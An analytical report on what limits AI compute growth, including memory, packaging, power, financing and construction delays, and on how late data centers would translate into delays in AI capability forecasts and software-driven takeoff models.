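An AI chip needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. A chipmaker with plenty of processors can't ship finished AI chips if it lacks either the memory or the packaging.

Packaging and memory were both in short supply in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated then that AI computing capacity had been growing by 50–60% a quarter since early 2023, but that their supply was growing too slowly to allow the even faster growth Elon Musk had described. More recently, analysts such as Li and Bye have worried more about memory. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects an "enormous incoming memory crunch", according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a secondhand summary of his views. He thinks American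 power supply can grow by 20 GW a year without much trouble.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The rise in H100 rental prices fits this, since 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newer chips have turned to the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

If chips were the only shortage, powered halls should be standing empty. CBRE's vacancy rate of 1.4% isn't enough to determine whether they are, because it covers only unleased space, and a tenant may lease a hall months before its chips arrive. The low rate does show that companies want powered space.

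The evidence suggests that powered data center halls and chips are both close to limiting compute growth, with the balance varying by site. We should expect this when companies order chips to match the buildings they plan to finish, and a delay in either then leaves the other unused. Solving the power problem might therefore not add much compute before memory became the limit.

### Borrowing for chips and buildings

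The largest companies show little sign yet of running out of money. 黄 (2026), in *恭喜你把现金流搞成负的！”亚马逊AI基建烧钱内幕曝光*, gives their planned capital spending for 2026 as $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $175 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total about $740 billion. Amazon raised its figure by $20 billion in July, according to RBN Energy.

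AI developers have less cash than these companies, so they depend more on lenders. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the buildout.

About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

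Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its support, partly because that debt is repaid last. So investors will lend against Anthropic's future revenue, but they charge noticeably more when no established company shares the risk.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and operate for Anthropic. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building only when the developers deliver it, so a construction delay also delays the money that repays the loans. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, the debt carries an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks this rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays.

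Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. AI lending was still growing in November, when the Bank of England warned about its pace. The Bank estimated that large cloud companies' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

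The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, and says existing commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also says that uncertainty over the pace of data center development has contributed to swings in asset prices. If enough sites open late, lenders may charge more to finance the next ones.

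Amazon already has less room to increase spending than its budget suggests. Its free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion over the 12 months ending in the second quarter, and it expects the figure to stay negative for about two years. It has also been trying to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and lease them back, according to 龙.

### Electricity is about 7% of the cost

Even a large increase in the price of electricity makes little difference to the cost of AI computing. In Epoch AI's cost model, the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, cooling and other overhead add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a site with 1 GW of IT power, the yearly electricity bill is:

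1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

That is 7% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. The table shows the effect of higher prices, including the 27 cents Newkirk and colleagues estimated for solar with batteries in West Texas.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | None |
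| 16.68 cents (double) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| 27 cents | $1.91 billion | $9.8 billion | 16% |

The price of electricity would have to rise about 15-fold to double the total cost. Electricity's share of the total depends somewhat on how long the servers last. If they last three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year and the share falls below 5%. If they last seven, the share is a little over 8%.

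Other estimates of electricity's share can be much higher because they leave out the cost of buying the chips. The analyst firm theCUBE Research cites an estimate for a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s in which energy makes up about 9% of the total cost over four years but about 32% of cash operating costs. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to build, while the 32% figure matters more once it has paid for the chips and is deciding whether to keep them running.

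The price of generating capacity on PJM's grid has risen even faster than in the table. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak hours and passes the cost on to customers. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 and reached $325 for 2028–29 in the July 2026 auction. For a site that draws 1.14 GW at its peak, the increase adds about $123 million a year, or 1.4% of the total cost, so even an 11-fold rise gives AI companies little reason to build less.

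Waiting costs far more. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of servers and networking at 24% of their purchase price, including the return investors expect. For $26 billion of equipment, that is about $520 million a month, almost as much as the site's electricity costs in a year.

That is why some analysts expect developers to pay to get around power shortages. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Developers have been paying for on-site power. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, which had been reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

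### What money can't speed up

Even if a developer is willing to pay more, it may not be able to get power sooner. Factories can make only so many large gas turbines a year, so higher offers from customers raise prices first. The Information reports that the turbine maker GE Vernova has raised its prices and profit margins.

Grid connections are even less responsive to price. Works in Progress describes the queues as first-come, first-served, which leaves some of the most valuable projects stuck behind less important ones. A developer may have to post a large deposit or promise to pay for power even if it doesn't use it, but SemiAnalysis notes that the utility often owes no penalty if the power is late. Permit hearings follow a legal process, so Oracle could not pay for an earlier decision on Project Jupiter.

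Paying more can also just move capacity from one buyer to another. If OpenAI outbids Anthropic for a set of turbines, OpenAI's campus opens earlier and Anthropic's opens later, while total AI compute stays about the same. Each developer can be right that more money would shorten its own delay, even though they can't all shorten their delays that way at once.

But total AI compute grows when an AI company outbids a company from another industry. At least three of the five developers in Anthropic's data center deals, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, have backgrounds in bitcoin mining, which also needs large power supplies. Their sites account for 830 MW of the 1.43 GW in those deals. AI companies can keep outbidding other industries for a while, though the supply of sites that already have power is limited.

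Higher prices can also lead manufacturers to expand. Fuel cells and small engines come from different factories than large turbines, so buying them adds to the total supply if those factories have room to grow. Whether money can solve the power problem therefore depends largely on the time available. For a site due in 2027, most of the equipment and grid capacity is already committed, and extra spending mainly affects who gets it. By 2030, today's high prices could have paid for new factories and power lines, as long as manufacturers trust that demand will last and governments approve the lines.

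We can't tell from cost estimates alone what limits compute growth, because electricity's small share of the total cost explains why companies will pay for power but not how fast the supply can grow. The deals Microsoft and Google have signed are better evidence, and they make a long nationwide halt unlikely. But much of the equipment in those contracts isn't powering chips yet.

### One company's shortage and the industry's

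A developer can be short of compute even when there is plenty worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Anthropic's compute shortage in early 2026 was partly due to the difficulty of predicting demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the company's servers couldn't keep up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and buying too much reduces their profits. Parekh, in *AI*, cites a New York Times report in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could grow 80-fold in a year. No sensible construction plan would have allowed for that much growth. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX show that it could solve part of the problem with money.

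Companies that are short of compute can't solve the problem by renting it if every supplier is full. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. RBN Energy reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that the shortage would probably continue into 2027. High rents for both old and new chips also point to a shortage across the industry.

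The main limit on growth can differ between companies too. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies are much smaller than Amazon and can't pay for a gigawatt campus with profits from other businesses, so money could well limit their growth while power limits Amazon's. If one of them gives up a powered site for lack of money, a richer company will probably take it over, and the world will lose little compute.

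### China and the Gulf

Power limits compute growth less in China than in the United States. China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, so the amount available at peak hours would be much lower. PJM, a US grid operator, counts on only 13% of solar capacity and 34% of onshore wind, compared with about 80% for coal and gas, according to CSIS. At those percentages, China's 2024 additions would supply roughly 90–170 GW at peak. Even the low end is three times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

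China is short of advanced chips because US export controls restrict what it can buy and its own factories can't yet make enough. In 2025, Dean projected that China's share of global AI compute would stay at about 12% through 2027. A delay in American construction wouldn't give China many more chips, since companies generally can't send their most advanced idle chips there. The delay would narrow the American lead only by slowing the United States down.

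The Gulf states have plenty of energy and large government investment funds, so they could host some of the chips that can't get power in the United States, if the US government allows the exports. The war in Iran has made this riskier. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

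The war also affects data centers far from the Gulf. The Bank of England reported in November that the conflict had pushed up energy prices and contributed to higher interest rates. The higher interest rates may matter more to an AI company. A 1 GW data center would cost roughly $0.7 billion more a year if investors wanted a return 2.75 percentage points higher, which is the gap between the two Anthropic loans. Doubling its electricity price would add slightly less.

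## Converting late capacity into later capability

Late buildings that reduce working compute delay AI by less than one might expect from the missing gigawatts, because a developer that triples its compute every year soon makes up the shortfall. To estimate the delay, a forecaster works out how much compute is missing, then how much earlier the developer had planned to reach the amount it has now.

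### From late sites to a lag in compute

Suppose a developer plans to multiply its compute by g every year, and a share f of every addition arrives d years late. The punctual part of its capacity matches the plan. The late part matches the plan as it stood d years earlier, when planned compute was smaller by a factor of g^d. So:

actual compute ÷ planned compute = (1 − f) + f × g^(−d)

lag in years = −ln(actual ÷ planned) ÷ ln g

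If compute triples every year and 40% of each addition arrives six months late, this gives:

0.6 + 0.4 × 3^(−0.5) ≈ 0.83

−ln(0.83) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.17 years

The developer has 83% of the compute it planned and is about two months behind. These inputs are realistic but somewhat pessimistic. SynMax expected almost 40% of US projects due in 2026 to run more than three months late, and Denton was about six months late.

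| Yearly growth | Share late | Delay | Compute compared with plan | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 40% | 6 months | 83% | 2.0 months |
| 3-fold | 20% | 6 months | 92% | 1.0 month |
| 3-fold | 40% | 1 year | 73% | 3.4 months |
| 3-fold | 100% | 6 months | 58% | 6.0 months |
| 3-fold | 40% | Never opens | 60% | 5.6 months |
| 2-fold | 40% | 6 months | 88% | 2.2 months |

The lag can't be longer than f × d, which is 2.4 months in the first row. The growth rate hardly affects the lag. Even if 40% of every addition never opened, a developer that triples its compute each year would be less than six months behind.

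Actual compute is the same fraction of planned compute every year, so it lags the plan by a fixed amount of time and still triples annually. If the delays stop, the late sites open and the lag disappears.

The share f should include only capacity whose lateness leaves the developer short of compute.

### Taking compute from customers

A developer can protect its research by giving customers less compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) expresses this tradeoff as a constraint that the shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research add up to one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same constraint and models a developer that gives half of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

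Both papers assume that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the same assumption, but the three papers share too much of their setup to count as independent support for it. If the square root is about right, research slows by a smaller percentage than compute falls. With 83% of the planned compute, research runs at 91% of the planned speed.

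The table applies this to a developer that planned for 100 units of compute and got 83.

| Response | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Speed of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100% |
| Cut everything equally | 42 | 4 | 37 | 91% |
| Take the whole cut from customers | 50 | 5 | 28 | 100% |
| Cut equally, then move safety compute to capability research | 46 | 0 | 37 | 96% |

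Protecting both kinds of research leaves customers with 38% less compute than planned. If revenue fell in proportion, a company with Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion, would give up about $4.4 billion a quarter to recover 9% of its research speed. It would probably lose less, because it could first cut compute for free users and its least profitable customers. Taking the compute from safety research instead would recover about half of the lost speed without reducing revenue, which is good reason to worry that companies will do this.

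If the developer trains for longer instead, a 100-day run takes 120 days on 83% of the planned chips, so the next model is only about 20 days late. But if the developer trains one model after another, each run also starts later, and the delays build up towards the full two months.

Moving compute between uses works much less well against a growth slowdown. Suppose a developer spends half of its compute on research, and its total compute doubles each year instead of tripling. To keep research compute tripling, the developer has to multiply research's share by 1.5 every year. After about 20 months, research would use all of the compute, leaving none to serve customers.

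### Linking time horizons to compute growth

The lead-time argument in Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is one reason to expect a growth slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete. Their model has two equations:

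Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute a developer spends on experiments.

The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the easy ones run out.

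The first equation implies that the growth of the time horizon depends on the growth of both parts of effective compute:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows fast, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, but faster improvement raises A and pulls the ratio back down. The two effects balance when:

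growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at current growth rates, algorithms get halfway to this balance within months. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so that C and E grow at the same rate. Substituting gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at fairly steady exponential rates. Under this equation, that is possible only if γ was constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

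The equations use logarithms, so "growth rate" here means the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Half the growth rate of something that triples every year is therefore growth by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, which means tripling every two years.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives about 0.89, so the time horizon should grow slightly more slowly than compute. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where the two grew at nearly the same rate.

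### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log graph of time horizon against compute. Groups of models with different algorithms should fall on parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues could test this prediction.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The paper measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in the 30 data points after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level.

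The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. This may be because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of data, which is inefficient for the biggest one. With an adjustment for that, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The paper describes its evidence as broadly consistent with its theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence on half of the theory, the claim that more experimental compute makes algorithms improve faster.

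The same figures imply that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess of 10. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

### 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's own forecast of its spending up to 2030, which The Information published in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

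In one forecast, AI reaches 50% reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a person a month. It would do so in 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches that standard later. Most or all of the progress toward an early milestone happens during the years of fast growth, while most of the progress toward a later one happens after growth has slowed. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only about two years.

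The delay is longer if γ falls as models get bigger, and the weaker results for the largest Llama and Qwen models are slight evidence that it does. Allowing for this raises the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. If γ rises instead, the main forecast overstates the delays.

### Does compute or labor limit better algorithms?

The model's most important assumption is that algorithms improve only through experimental compute. The second equation has no term for researchers, so adding more of them, or AI systems that do the same work, has no effect in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a rapid takeoff driven by software alone, and that their model stops applying if one begins.

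They also added human labor to the formula. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the staff grows slowly. If AI made the effective amount of research labor grow tenfold a year while compute grew threefold, the same formula would give a cut of only about 25%.

Some historical evidence suggests that compute is the limit. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic improvements and tested some of them on a small language model. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The Transformer and its relatives reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that improvements that depend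 on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

If the biggest ideas show their value only in large experiments, a developer short of compute will find fewer of them. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that experiments that leading developers consider small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

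DeepSeek-V3 supports both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so clever engineering made up for a lot of missing hardware. But Josephson finds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale. His team ran its tests on a model with only 165 million parameters and left out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

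More recent evidence points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. If so, compute was not the only limit on algorithmic progress even before the slowdown the model was built to study.

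### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling in Whitfill and colleagues' data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the long-run trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours early in the year, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

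METR revised its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

At that pace, one-month tasks would arrive around the middle of 2027, earlier than even the forecast in which compute growth never slows. This casts doubt on the link between compute and time horizons, though it doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because the two compute paths barely differ until 2028. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. If time horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, research compute should also be growing about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's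 spending on compute is growing threefold and Anthropic's fourfold. Cheaper computing narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

METR's time horizon measurements are uncertain, but that probably doesn't explain the faster growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A consistent error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

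Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The steady growth up to 2025 includes the easier increase, so it is weaker evidence for a constant γ than it appears.

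Results on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary research work, either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If Naam is right, milestones for real work are further away, and a growth slowdown would delay them more.

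### One milestone, two kinds of delay

A one-off lag and a growth slowdown are easiest to tell apart by comparing when AI reaches a fixed milestone. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in December 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months, and gives the number of months until AI completes longer tasks with a 50% success rate. A work month is 167 hours and a work year is 2,000.

| Scenario | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
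|---|---|---|
| No delay | 7 months | 20 months |
| One-off lag of two months | 9 months | 22 months |
| Compute growth halves, and compute drives all progress | 15 months | 41 months |
| Compute growth halves, and compute drives about 40% of progress | 9 months | 26 months |

The lag delays each milestone by two months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, halving compute growth delays the nearer milestone by seven months and the farther one by twenty.

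The 40% in the last row comes from comparing their multiplier with the current pace. Tripling compute each year should multiply the time horizon by about 2.6 a year, which is roughly 40% of the current tenfold growth in logarithmic terms. If something else drives the rest and doesn't slow down, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by only about a fifth.

By the same reasoning, the two-month lag is probably an overestimate. With 83% of the planned compute, the time horizon would be about 15% shorter than planned, and at the current pace AI would close that gap in under a month.

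When a slowdown begins matters as much as its size. If compute growth halves in January 2028 instead of now, AI can already do one-month tasks by then, so that milestone isn't delayed. The one-year milestone would come about seven months late if compute drives all progress. Delays to data centers planned for 2028 can therefore have a large effect on a forecast for 2030 without changing one for 2027.

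### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, includes compute growth directly in its forecasts. Its model estimates how much effective compute a company needs for an Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date depends on how quickly more training compute and better software provide that amount. A forecaster can therefore represent late data centers as slower growth in compute.

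The required amount is hard to estimate. The original model derived it from time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, because better software only improves models once it is used to train them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also means that a shortage of training compute can delay progress in a second way, since new methods have to wait for a run that can use them.

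A simpler forecast in the same update has no compute input. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The only way to include a compute slowdown is to lengthen the doubling time. At six months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives about four months later.

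In their review of AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they already expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before any boost from automated research. Anyone who pushes their dates back to account for slower data center construction may be counting the same slowdown twice.

Data centers don't appear to have caused the large changes in the project's forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of three to five years in the median date for full coding automation to better modeling, mainly of how AI automates AI research. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), partly because they had cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late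 2029 to mid-2028, and by August to November 2027.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, after METR's findings about Anthropic, all its contributors expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A two-month lag in compute is small compared with any of these changes, or with the disagreement between forecasters. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

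The model has also been applied to a delay similar to one caused by late data center construction. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

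Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research on the next. Lifland estimates that if developers did this throughout a takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same takeoff model as Lifland and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

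A two-week delay to every model therefore sets back AI progress more than a six-week delay to one model. A data center that is late for a single training run is like the six-week delay, as long as experiments continue elsewhere. Late construction would matter more if it held up every new model.

### Mistakes in adjusting a forecast

Forecasters who extend the compute trend often count ordinary delays twice, because the trend already includes them. They should adjust only for delays getting worse. If 40% of each addition used to arrive three months late and now arrives six months late, the lag grows from 1.1 months to 2.0, so the right adjustment is about 0.9 months. A forecast that starts from promised opening dates needs the full 2.0-month adjustment, because those dates don't include the usual delays.

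Treating announced capacity as the plan causes a larger error. In the hypothetical pipeline used earlier to compare delay statistics, companies announced 3,000 MW, a skeptical forecaster expected 1,600 MW, and 1,550 MW opened. If this happened every year and the missing capacity never arrived, the developer would be seven months behind the announcements but only 11 days behind the skeptical forecast.

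Forecasters can also overestimate how much capacity is late by treating delays as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose that slow grid connections, late turbines and a shortage of electricians each delay 20% of capacity. Adding them up gives 60%. If the problems affect sites independently, some sites have more than one, and 49% of capacity is late. If they all affect the same sites, only 20% is late, but solving one problem may not speed up any of it.

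Shared causes of delay also make very bad years more likely. If 20 equal sites each have a 40% chance of opening six months late and the delays are independent, about eight will be late on average, and the chance that 15 or more are late is about 1 in 600. But if all 20 depend on one decision, such as whether Texas lifts its pause on new grid connections, there is a 40% chance that all of them are late.

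The expected lag is similar, at 2.0 months with independent delays and 2.4 months with a shared one. The range is very different, because the shared delay causes either no lag or a six-month lag. A forecaster who treats the sites as independent will get the average nearly right but be far too confident that a six-month lag won't happen.

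## Judging delays once AI speeds up AI research

Most ways of converting lost compute into lost time assume that humans do the research. AI has started to do much of it, so better software now gives a developer better and cheaper researchers as well as better products. The developer might then be able to keep improving its models on the chips it already has. Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns assumes this can't happen. If it can, a late data center may delay AI progress much less than their forecast implies. But AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas, so a shortage could also delay progress more.

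### More researchers from the same chips

Suppose a developer has an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the number of copies it can run as:

number of copies = A × K ÷ c

K is the compute available for running the AI, c is the compute one copy needs, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A doubles the number of copies without any new chips. The extra copies help find the next improvement, which allows still more copies.

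Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so this loop can speed up or fade. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a number, r, to describe this balance, and progress speeds up only if r is above 1. It equals λ ÷ β in the equation for algorithmic progress, where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is just below the threshold, but it describes experimental compute and is too uncertain to show whether r is above 1. Even with r above 1, returns fall as software approaches its maximum efficiency.

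### Can researchers replace experiments?

Extra thinking can make up for some missing experiments. A careful researcher may need one test where a careless one needs ten, but some ideas can only be shown to work by testing them on a large model.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits what any amount of labor can achieve. With equal weight on both inputs, the standard formula is:

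research effort = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of labor times compute. The table shows how much research speeds up if labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
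| 0.83 (mild complements) | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change | No change |

The limit in the third row comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which rounds it to 30. At that limit, a year of progress at today's speed would take 11 days. That pace wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and more labor could no longer compensate. So a compute bottleneck can still allow years of progress in a few months before it eventually ends a software-driven acceleration.

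Whitfill and Wu work out when progress on fixed compute would keep accelerating without limit. If labor and compute are substitutes, λ has to be larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labor's share of research has to be larger than β. If labor and compute are complements, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this last case fairly implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion by itself.

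They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

But a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, and those have become much more expensive. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements.

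The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also makes a result near zero likely from the start, because the calculation controls for training compute, which they had used to derive research compute. The first version has a problem too, because adding training compute to the calculation changed σ a lot, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

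The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls the conflict between these estimates the crux of the debate and treats it as unsettled, and newer models don't settle it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies a different obstacle, the research tasks that only humans can do, and leaves out shortages of experiments and training compute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes physical constraints and the delay between a discovery and its use, but as a theoretical model it can't show how limiting those constraints are.

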